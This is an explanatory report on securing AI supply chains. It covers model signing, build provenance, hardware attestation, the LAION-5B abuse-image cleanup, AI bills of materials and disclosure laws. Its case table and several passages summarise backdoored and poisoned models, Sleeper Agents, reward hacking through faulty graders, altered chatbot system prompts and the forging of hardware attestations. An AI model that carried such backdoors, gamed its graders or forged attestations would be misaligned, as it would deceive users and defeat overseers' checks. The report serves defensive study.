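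Signing only a model's weights doesn't stop an attack hidden in the accompanying files, such as templates, as Arif and colleagues found with their own attack. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs does stop it, but they say this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as text they can edit freely. An old release also keeps its valid signature, so the vendor must specify which version it wants. Otherwise, an intruder could supply an earlier version with a known fault.

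### A public log of signatures

Keyless signing also records each signature in Rekor, a public log. The idea comes from the web. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, which issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, and engineers responded by creating public logs of all such certificates. Someone who takes over a developer's account can still sign a bad model, but the signature appears in the log, where the developer can spot it. The log also makes it harder to secretly give one customer a special version.

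The log's operator must not be able to remove entries unnoticed, so the log is a *Merkle tree*. With eight entries, a program hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, and finally a single hash called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each of the three levels, and the vendor uses them to recompute the root. A proof in a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so 30 are enough for a billion entries. Outsiders still have to keep old roots and check that each new one extends them.

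All this takes little computing time. When the signing library's developers tested it on a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing took about a second for the 30 GB of files in Llama 3.1 8B and 32 minutes for the 2.3 TB in Llama 3.1 405B. Signing added less than a second in both cases.

Signing adds little overhead, which is a good argument for signing models now. Attackers have already put malware and lookalike models on hubs, and researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that could have let strangers upload files under other people's names. A thief with such a token could replace Rowan but could not sign the replacement with the developer's Google account. Hubs could sign models during upload, without waiting for every training program to support signing. This would get around the objection that AI software changes too quickly for a standard to settle. But if the hub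 also confirmed the publisher's identity, an intruder inside the hub might be able to sign as anyone.

### Signed steps and build levels

A signature does not show how the developer made the model, and LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 had a valid signature. The *in-toto* framework records how software is made as a series of signed steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files.

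For Rowan-Blend-4bit, one signed note might cover the compression and another the upload. A program checks that the right person signed each note and that the files produced by compression are the ones entering the upload step. If someone swapped the weights between the two steps, the hashes would differ. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a model signature wraps its manifest in an in-toto statement, but the manifest describes only the finished files.

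Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scale for how much protection a build record offers. SLSA's *Build* defines build levels from 0 to 3.

| Level | What the producer needs | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how it built the package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version | Anyone can forge the record |
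| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build | Someone interferes with the build itself |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build | The source code is malicious, or an attacker controls the service |

If LiteLLM had met level 2, users who checked for a signed record would have detected the March attack, which bypassed the project's pipeline. Level 3 also requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. Version 1.2 of the specification adds separate levels for source code, which the build levels don't cover. SLSA also has a draft track for detecting tampering with the core components of the build machine.

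### Why training is harder to record

A software build usually has a manageable list of inputs, takes minutes or hours, and can give the same result twice. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite continuous tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, produced identical bytes when rebuilt. An outsider can therefore check a Debian build record by rebuilding the package, rather than having to trust the record.

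A record of Rowan's training would have to cover billions of web pages, weeks of work on a large cluster, restarts after chip failures and many random choices. Checking the record by repeating the training is also harder, because even an honest second run normally gives different weights. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources and hardware to the OMS file, but a signature proves only who signed that information, not that it is accurate.

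The developer could commit to a dataset by building a Merkle tree from its documents and publishing the root. With some extra cryptography, it could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the dataset without revealing the others. Building the commitment for 100 million items takes about a minute and a half, and each proof takes a tiny fraction of a second. But the developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

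Models also keep changing after release. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning may alter only some weights, that adapters add new ones, and that a server may combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. Each maker can sign its own part, but the combined system that the customer uses may have no signature.

### The copy that people actually run

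The shop assistant's vendor runs a compressed copy of Rowan-Blend, so a signature on the original weights doesn't cover the compressed file. The hobbyist who compressed the model could sign the copy, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign a backdoored copy.

Repeating the compression would be a better check, and Liu and Tsai investigated whether this is possible for popular models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a format for models that run on ordinary computers, and could assess 198. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, by a generous count. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. Nineteen model pages named the release of the compression program, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding settings. This is partly because GGUF has no field for these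 details.

The rounding setting matters because a program can calculate a × b + c in two ways. It can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the program rounds twice, because 5.6088 first becomes 5.61, and 0.0088 if it rounds once. Such a difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

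Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one. After they added the rounding setting and copied the precision of each part of the model from the published files, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers.

They also needed the publisher's own calibration file, which holds statistics about how much each weight matters. Recalculating it for one model from the same text gave slightly different statistics, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights.

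A short signed record of these details would therefore let outsiders check many compressed models. An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. In Liu and Tsai's tests, changes scattered across up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for rounding differences, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit. Even an exact match would not have exposed the attack by Egashira and colleagues, because that attack did not tamper with the compression step.

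### What a processor can attest

Nobody is likely to repeat Rowan's training, but secure hardware could produce evidence while it runs. A *trusted execution environment* is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the cloud company's administrators. The processor encrypts the area's memory. It also hashes the software it first loads there and signs this hash, called a *measurement*, with a key that the chip's maker has certified.

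An auditor sends the machine a fresh random number to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the expected program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup for AI in which an Intel processor attests to the protected virtual machine and NVIDIA's graphics chip supplies a second report. The connections between the chips are also encrypted.

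Rowan's developer could use this to run a training program that hashes the dataset, trains the model, hashes the weights and puts both hashes into the signed statement. If someone altered the program's loss function beforehand, the measurement would change. An intruder who took over the machine's operating system could not read or alter the protected memory.

However, the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start. An open Ray dashboard, like those in the ShadowRay attacks, would be part of the genuine software, and strangers could still submit jobs through it. The model would also still train on poisoned documents, and the statement would contain their correct hash.

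### The cost in speed

Running AI on protected chips is called *confidential computing*. Most published evidence on it covers serving models rather than training them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measure how quickly models answer on NVIDIA's H100. Asad and Grunseid included training in their tests of the newer B200.

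| Test | Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Answering, H100 | 4 to 8% less text per second |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering, one H100, two models | 15.0% and 17.5% less text per second; 22% and 28% longer wait for the first word |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering, B200, tuned software | About 1 to 3% less text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering, one B200, standard software | About 35 to 39% less text per second |
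| Asad and Grunseid | Training, eight B200s | Steps 10 to 13% longer, and 24% longer in a run with 8-bit numbers |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the figures in the table because they are percentages of the slower, protected speed rather than the normal speed.

Much of the variation comes from software. Each command to a protected B200 goes through an encrypted channel, which increases the time it takes from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a program that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When they bundled the commands into one, the program took only 4% longer with protection. Training is harder to speed up because the chips have to encrypt the results they constantly exchange.

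Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures. They used a single machine, whereas developers train the largest models on many. Protection also blocked the usual fast route between graphics chips in different machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect, so the training figure may be too low for a large cluster. None of the three studies reports a signed record of a training run.

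### Forged attestations

In October 2025 researchers announced a way to forge the attestation itself. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to watch the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

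The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text. An observer can't read the text but can recognise repetitions, and the researchers used these to recover a secret key that Intel's attestations depend on, even though the processor had Intel's fully trusted status. With the key, they could sign false statements about any software on any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI programs with no protection, and the checks still passed. AMD's equivalent technology was vulnerable to a related attack.

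Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last, because Intel indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors.

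The chip makers' position is reasonable for a vendor that rents machines in a large cloud company's guarded building and mainly fears intruders from the internet. It is much less reassuring if Rowan's developer wants to prove to outsiders how it trained the model on machines it owns and can physically access. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors in known, secure locations, which some services had started to do, but the auditor then has to trust whoever guards the building.

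### Four questions about a model

Before accepting Rowan, the vendor would want to know who made it, whether its copy has the right bytes, which process produced it and how it will behave.

| Mechanism | Who made it? | Are these the same bytes? | Which process ran? | How will the model behave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No answer | Yes, if the hash came from a safe source | No answer | No answer |
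| Model signature | The holder of a certain key or account | Yes, for every file in the manifest | No answer | No answer |
| Public log | Which account signed, and when | Lets customers check that they have the same version | No answer | No answer |
| in-toto and SLSA records | Who carried out the steps, or which service built it | Yes, if the vendor compares the hashes in the record | The recorded one, if the people or service were honest | No answer |
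| Hardware attestation | Which chip ran the program, but not who the developer is | Yes, if the program included the files' hashes | The program loaded at the start, unless someone forged the statement | No answer |

The last column is the same throughout because these mechanisms deal with identities, files and programs, and none of them tests the model's answers. Rowan could pass every check in the table and still have a backdoor from poisoned web pages.

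### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its NGC catalogue with OMS. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that the foundation and its partners also built the format into Google's Kaggle. Hugging Face has long offered an older method, in which publishers sign their uploads with a personal key. Jiang and others (2023) and Schorlemmer and others (2024) found that publishers had used it for fewer than 2% of the hub's models. There seems to be no comparable figure for OMS.

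The history of software packages suggests that making signatures optional isn't enough. PyPI once let programmers upload signatures made with personal keys, but few did, and nobody could verify a significant share of those signatures. PyPI eventually dropped the feature. Maven Central, the main collection of Java packages, requires signatures, so its packages have them.

Nobody appears to have counted how many users check a model's signature before loading it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that checking signatures on the servers that download the models "remains manual". The closest thing it found to an automatic check is a Sigstore program that Red Hat includes in one of its products. The program verifies a model before the software that uses it starts, but only if an administrator has labelled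 that software for checking.

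## Tracing a bad dataset: LAION-5B and bills of materials

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion web addresses and captions, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The German non-profit LAION had compiled the index from the public web, and developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. LAION withdrew the index at once and published a cleaned version eight months later. By then developers had trained many models on the old version, and nobody had a list of those models.

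### Searching five billion links

Thiel could not legally go looking for such images, usually called child sexual abuse material or CSAM. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) therefore relied on fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations already knew. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the search began with a tip from outside the university and that a first sample produced no matches.

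From September 2023, Thiel sent the web addresses of the entries that looked riskiest to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches a picture, computes a fingerprint that still matches after small changes to the picture, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Stanford researchers never viewed the abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view such material, confirmed or rejected the matches. Thiel then extended the search to similar entries and used a classifier from the organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. Finally, he compared exact hashes with a list held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

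PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second. At that speed, checking the whole index would have taken about 37 years, so Thiel tested only hundreds of thousands of entries. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* gives the result as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Most people quote the second figure, which is a minimum. About 30% of the addresses Thiel tried no longer worked, although they may well have worked when developers downloaded their training pictures. He guessed that the real number could be two to five times what he found.

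LAION had filtered the index with its own software and a set of keywords before releasing it. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

### Publishing a correction without publishing the links

LAION took the index and the smaller LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks.

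Correcting the index was harder than withdrawing it. Datasets like this one are usually kept in a version-control system that records every change. If LAION had deleted a few thousand entries and published the new version, anyone could have compared it with the old one and obtained a list of working links to illegal images. Thiel had first expected to find the links and have them removed, but came to think the datasets needed much bigger changes.

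LAION (2024) describes how it got around this in Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied some more. LAION compared them with hashes of its own pictures, which it had computed in 2023 because of the poisoning study by Carlini and colleagues. A defence against people who buy expired domains thus allowed LAION to find illegal images without opening a single link. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. (The matches from the separate lists add up to 2,861, presumably because some links were on more than one.)

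LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that looked suspicious, and 176 million in a stricter version. Anyone who compares the old index with the new one sees tens of millions of deletions, and at most one in 29,000 of them is a link from the lists. People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry missing from the new version.

The figure of 2,236 covers only exact copies of images that these organisations knew about by July 2024, so LAION is too confident in calling it a strict upper bound and saying it refutes claims of many thousands. The broader removal probably caught many of the other images, but nobody has counted them.

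Lists of known abuse images don't help find other unwanted material. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. In May 2024, the organisation sent LAION 399 links. LAION could confirm that only some of them led to private information, but it removed all the matching links from the dataset. The photos were legal, and someone had to find them one by one.

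### The models that had already learned from it

Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on the dataset. What a model learns is spread across its weights, so a developer can't delete one picture's contribution. The sure way to remove it is to train again without the picture, which is expensive. Retraining also produces a new model, while the old one stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it.

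Even retraining without the illegal images might not have stopped the models from producing abuse imagery. Thiel doesn't claim that those images were the main reason the models could produce it. A model trained on legal pictures of adult sexual activity and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, though the illegal images probably made this worse. Thiel therefore suggested also leaving out one of the two legal categories. A list of bad files would not have led to this suggestion, because it would cover only the illegal images.

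He wanted platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures. Nine days after the report appeared, he knew of no withdrawals. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when the company Runway ML took it down. A researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway a few days earlier why it was still there. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of research models that it no longer actively maintained. Google had acted before the scandal. According to Fortune (2023), it built its Imagen model on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release the model, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data.

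Withdrawing a model from a hub stops new downloads from that page but does not remove the models derived from it. Thiel estimated that there were "probably thousands" of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset.

This had several causes. Each developer had fetched the pictures from their original websites, so there was no central record of who had used them. Developers of closed models seldom said what they had trained on. People who fine-tuned or merged models could leave out the parent model's name, as they still can on Hugging Face. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treats the case as an extreme example of a general problem, that developers don't have clear records of their training material or don't share them.

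### What a bill of materials would record

The usual proposal for closing this gap is an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to find out whether a product contains a package with a newly discovered flaw. The two common formats for software bills, CycloneDX and SPDX, now also have fields for models and datasets, which SPDX added in version 3.0. In its guideline, Germany's cybersecurity agency accepts nothing older than CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025).

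| What the bill records | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of the type "machine-learning model", with a model card attached | An AI package |
| Training data | Datasets listed in the model card, each of which can have its own entry | A "trained on" link to a dataset package |
| Parent models | A pedigree section with ancestors, descendants and variants | A "descendant of" link to another package |
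| Origin of the data | A description, plus the data's owners, stewards and custodians | How the makers collected the data and how they prepared it |
| Sensitive content | A classification and a list of sensitive data types | Whether there is sensitive personal information, and a confidentiality level |
| Known faults | Technical limitations, ethical risks, fairness assessments | Limitations, known bias, a safety risk rating |

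CycloneDX and SPDX record much the same information. CycloneDX puts most of the information about a model in one place, which is convenient for a person reading about that model. SPDX spreads it over separate entries joined by named links, which suits a program that follows a chain from dataset to model to derived model. In either format, the record lacks whatever the maker leaves out, and most of these fields are optional.

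Suppose a company called Heron Labs had trained an image generator in the summer of 2022 and written a bill for it. The part about training data might have read like this:

- Model: Heron 1, by Heron Labs, with the SHA-256 hash of its weights.
- Parent model: none, trained from scratch.
- Dataset: LAION-5B, English part, used for the main training run, with the index's web address and hash.
- Provenance: links and captions that LAION took from Common Crawl and filtered; Heron Labs downloaded the pictures in June 2022.
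- Sensitivity: public pictures, including copyrighted works and identifiable people.

On the day of Thiel's report, a program searching a collection of such bills for "LAION-5B" would have found Heron 1 in seconds. If a hobbyist had fine-tuned Heron 1 and listed its hash as the parent, the program would have found that model too. Hugging Face could then have warned the users of both.

The bill would not have revealed the illegal images. Heron Labs would have filled in the sensitivity field in good faith, and the entry would have looked harmless until somebody examined the data. The bill also doesn't show which pictures the addresses delivered in June 2022, because the hash identifies only the index. To record that, Heron Labs would have had to keep the hash of every picture it downloaded.

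A maker can list its model's ancestors, but it can't know who will build on the model later, so the CycloneDX field for descendants is of little use. To recall a dataset, somebody has to collect everyone's bills of materials in one searchable place, and models without a bill will still be missing.

### What governments ask for

The Australian Cyber Security Centre updated its guidance in March 2026 with help from foreign agencies, including the US National Security Agency. ASD's ACSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, lists new advice on quarantining outside data and testing it before use. In the full text, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the agencies tell organisations to "require and maintain" an AI bill of materials or something equivalent. They also suggest asking suppliers questions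 such as where the training data came from, and recommend that contracts include a right to audit. This is advice for buyers and builders, and it binds a supplier only if a customer puts it in the contract.

In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a list of 50 elements, in seven groups, that such a bill should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Ten elements describe the bill itself, thirteen describe each model, and ten describe each dataset, including its hash, provenance and sensitivity. A model's description should name the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from. The agencies stress that the list is not mandatory and that a bill alone does not secure a supply chain, because it has to be connected to tools that search for known vulnerabilities.

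Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, think the G7 list misses its purpose. Unlike the 2021 US list that established software bills of materials, it sets no minimum, because nobody has to follow it. They also find some of its elements too vague for a computer to process. "Security controls", for example, could mean almost anything from encryption to door locks. They would rather start with a short list that every supplier can manage and extend it later, as happened with software. This seems right for a recall, where a few fields that everybody fills in are more useful than a long list that most people leave blank. A dataset's name and hash and the parent model's hash would have been enough to find Heron's descendants.

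For ordinary software, agencies still use a shorter list. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and many foreign partners issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates the 2021 list. It applies to all software, including AI systems, although ASD's ACSC (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

Two laws go further and require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers use the European Commission's template to name the large public datasets, list the websites they took the most content from, and describe licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data in general terms. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to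 comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and in serious cases require the developer to withdraw or recall a model.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Anyone who substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it, must also post a summary, but the twelve points do not include the identity of the parent model.

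| Rule or guidance | Who discloses | To whom | Detail about training data | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, March 2026 | Suppliers of AI systems and components | Their customers | A bill of materials or equivalent, with data sources and known limitations | Only through a contract |
| G7 list, May 2026 | Developers and deployers | Whoever receives the bill | Ten elements for each dataset, including its hash | No |
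| EU AI Act, training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | The public | Names of large public datasets, the main websites, general descriptions of the rest | Yes |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI, including those who modify it | The public | A high-level summary on twelve points | Yes |

The binding rules require the least detail. A summary under either law should have revealed that a model used LAION-5B, because the dataset was large, public and well known. Neither law requires the hashes that would show which version a developer used or which pictures it downloaded. The AI Act requires much fuller records for high-risk systems, including where the data came from, but not a bill of materials as such. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (June 2026) described the Act's parallel obligations as binding once in effect,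 and suggested that companies could use the G7 list to help meet some of them.

### How much developers disclose

Researchers led from Stanford grade large AI companies each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In December 2025, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. The researchers had revised their questions, so a harder test may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were especially secretive about their training data.

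Open models are easier to examine, though their documentation is often thin. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for models on Hugging Face from the information in the models' repositories. Every bill had all the required fields, so a regulator who checked only formal validity would have passed them all. But substantive information about the model, such as its limitations or a meaningful description, was often weak or missing.

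Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its data either. LAION points out that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma publish weights without disclosing how they built their datasets. After his report, Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion seemed safer, but that their makers said less about how they had trained them.

### Objections and replies

Developers mainly object that their choice of data is a trade secret, an argument xAI made in a lawsuit against California's law at the end of 2025. Competitors would learn a good deal about how a company builds its models from a full list of datasets with proportions. They would learn much less from the names of large public datasets, which they already know exist, and the names matter most for a recall.

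Some developers also fear that disclosure will get them sued, and the LAION case suggests that they have reason to. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was open. Developers with closed datasets got no such scrutiny, though he suspects that many have the same problem. The legal position of people who held copies was also unclear, because laws on possessing such images hardly address the case of someone with a thousand of them among nearly six billion pictures. A voluntary system therefore puts developers who disclose at a disadvantage. Requiring everyone to disclose reduces that disadvantage, and a rule protecting developers who promptly report and remove illegal material would probably reduce it further.

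A harder objection is that outsiders can't verify the list. If Heron Labs had left LAION-5B out of its bill, even a signed one, nobody could have proved the omission from the weights alone. But the bill is a written statement to customers or a regulator, so someone who later discovers it is false can hold the company responsible for it, which they couldn't do if the company had said nothing.

Disclosure can also help attackers. They can use a list of packages to choose which ones to compromise, and Carlini and colleagues used LAION's public index to find which domains to buy. In the abuse case, a precise public correction would have done harm, so LAION hid the dangerous deletions among harmless ones and gave the new dataset only to people who state their affiliation and agree to conditions. The risk seems smaller for ordinary packages, because attackers can often work out what a product contains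 without a list, while its customers usually don't have the time.

Several of these objections are weaker if developers disclose the details to an auditor and publish only a summary. The LAION clean-up worked in a similar way. Child-protection organisations hold images that nobody else may hold, and they gave LAION hashes of them, which reveal nothing about the images to anyone who doesn't already have them. A developer with a secret dataset could check it against such hashes on its own premises while an auditor watched, and publish only the number of matches and what it did about them. Thiel would go further and open closed datasets to public audit.

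A private check of this kind can find only what is already on a list, and no list exists for new backdoors or well-written falsehoods. An auditor would also need access to the training system's logs to confirm that the developer trained on the files it shows the auditor.

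## What the cases have in common, applied to one tool

In most cases so far, somebody accepted a bad component because it came from the usual place, such as the official package index or a well-known dataset. The table compares ten cases. It includes experiments and a mathematical result because nobody has documented a real attack for some layers.

| Case | Layer | What the attacker needed | How it spread | Damage | How it came to light | How to undo it | Check that could have caught it |
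|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Software package | A stolen publishing token | Downloads from PyPI | Code | Faulty malware froze a programmer's computer | Reinstall, replace every secret | Comparing the package with its public source |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Build pipeline | A key the company forgot to revoke | PyPI and container images | Code | Security firms noticed within minutes | Reinstall, replace every secret | Accepting builds only from the exact source repository |
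| Malicious models on Hugging Face | Model file | A free account | Downloads | Code | A security firm reported them | Clean the machine, replace every secret | Refusing formats that can run code |
| Poisoned web data (experiments) | Training data | 60 dollars for expired domains, or 250 documents for a simple backdoor | Web crawls, then weights | Behaviour | Researchers planted it | Retrain without the poison | Hashes for pictures; nothing reliable for text |
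| Undetectable backdoors (proof) | Training algorithm | Control of the training | Delivery of the finished model | Behaviour | No practical inspection finds them | Retrain with another supplier | A proof of correct training that uses the buyer's random numbers |
| ByteDance intern (alleged) | Training code | A place on the team | Not beyond one project, according to ByteDance | Disrupted training | ByteDance has not explained | Repeat the lost work | Probably comparing the running code with the reviewed version |
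| ShadowRay | Training cluster | A dashboard open to the internet | From cluster to cluster in the second wave | Code; no altered model reported | A security firm investigated | Rebuild the machines, replace secrets, check the weights | Scanning from outside for open dashboards |
| Reward hacking (experiment) | Grader | Nothing; the graders were faulty | Reinforcement learning | Behaviour | Researchers tested for it | Retrain with repaired graders | Giving the grader wrong answers |
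| *Sleeper Agents* (experiment) | Fine-tuning | Control of the fine-tuning | Persisted through later training | Behaviour | Researchers planted it | Return to the model before fine-tuning | A trigger scanner, for some backdoors |
| LAION-5B | Dataset | Nothing; the filtering was poor | Copies of the index, then models | Illegal content, and probably behaviour | A researcher compared fingerprints | Clean the index, retrain the models | Comparing entries with lists of known images before release |

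The most dependable checks compare two things that should match, such as a package and its source. Such a comparison is rarely possible with poisoned text.

The criminals in the table wanted passwords and computing time, and every case in it where a tool's behaviour was compromised is an experiment, a proof or an accident. But people do tamper with the behaviour of AI tools. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents that year in which users of the chatbot Grok on X got a version with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

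### Replacing a password and retraining a model

A company that installed a malicious LiteLLM release can reinstall a clean one and replace its keys, but the thief will still have any data the malware copied, such as patients' letters from a clinic. If the malware could also write to the folder with the model's weights, the clinic has to compare those weights with a copy stored elsewhere.

Altered weights may need retraining from the last version that the fault had not reached. If someone planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data, the base model is still clean, and the owner can remove the examples and fine-tune again. If the bad examples were in the base model's training data, the owner has to find another base model and make a new adapter, because the old adapter works only with the old base. A fault that entered early therefore takes more work to remove. The owner also has to know when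 it entered, which is seldom clear from a strange answer.

### A clinic's letter-drafting assistant

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant, built from common parts, that turns a doctor's notes into a letter to the patient. The doctor corrects and signs each letter. Staff downloaded an open-weight model and trained an adapter on 8,000 of the clinic's old letters. The model runs on a rented cloud server and receives the doctors' requests through a gateway such as LiteLLM.

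| Part | Evidence available | What it proves | What stays unknown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Developer's signature on every file; safetensors format; a clean trigger scan | The clinic has the developer's files, and loading the weights runs no code | Poisoned training data; triggers the scan misses | Accept it for drafts that a doctor signs |
| Private dataset | A list of sources, versions and hashes; a log of who changed what | The letters have not changed since the clinic made the list | Errors or planted letters from before that | Freeze a copy, let few people edit it and read a sample |
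| Adapter | Signed training record; results on letters kept out of training | Who trained it and, if the record is true, on what; how it does on typical letters | Its behaviour on unusual notes | Test it together with the exact model that doctors will use |
| Gateway | Lock file with hashes; build record naming the source repository | Which version the clinic runs and where it came from | Malicious code or flaws in that source | Fix the version and give it keys for this tool only |
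| Cloud service | Hardware attestation; a contract | Which program the server loaded at the start, unless someone forged the statement | What happened afterwards; who can reach the machine | Use a provider with guarded buildings, and pay for protected chips if the clinic can spare the speed |

The clinic has the most control over its own letters, but it might examine them least because they feel safe. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that records each data source's version, origin and hash, along with the preprocessing steps and statistics such as the number of tokens. Even a simple count is useful. If the clinic exported 8,000 letters and the training program read 8,250, somebody should find out where the other 250 came from. In the poisoning experiments, the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data, so 250 extra letters among 8,000 are too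 many to ignore.

The coalition also recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying it before the next training step, which takes little computation for a small adapter. The clinic should then test the assembled assistant with pairs of notes that differ in one detail, such as the patient's age or the dose of a drug, and check that the letter changes only where it should. These tests can find mistakes and some biases, but probably not a backdoor.

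On this evidence, the clinic can reasonably use the assistant to draft letters but should not let it send them on its own. The doctor's signature is the last check, and that check may weaken over time, because a doctor who has signed forty good letters in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

### Two illustrations with made-up probabilities

Nobody has measured how often packages carry malware or models carry backdoors, so both calculations here are illustrations. Suppose each of the 11,508 packages in the reference stack of Cesarano and Monperrus has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is malicious is

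1 − (1 − 0.00001)^11,508 ≈ 10.9%.

With a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, the result was 68%, so the answer depends heavily on a rate that nobody knows.

The packages are also not independent, because many of them share maintainers, publishing accounts and build tools. Suppose 115 accounts each published about 100 packages, and a thief had a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting into any given account. The chance of at least one malicious package would fall to about 0.1%, but a single theft could produce a hundred of them. The average number of malicious packages would be 0.115 with or without sharing. Real thieves probably aim for shared accounts, which would raise the odds again. Cesarano and Monperrus point out a similar link between training and serving, which often start from the same ready-made NVIDIA container image, so one update to that image changes both.

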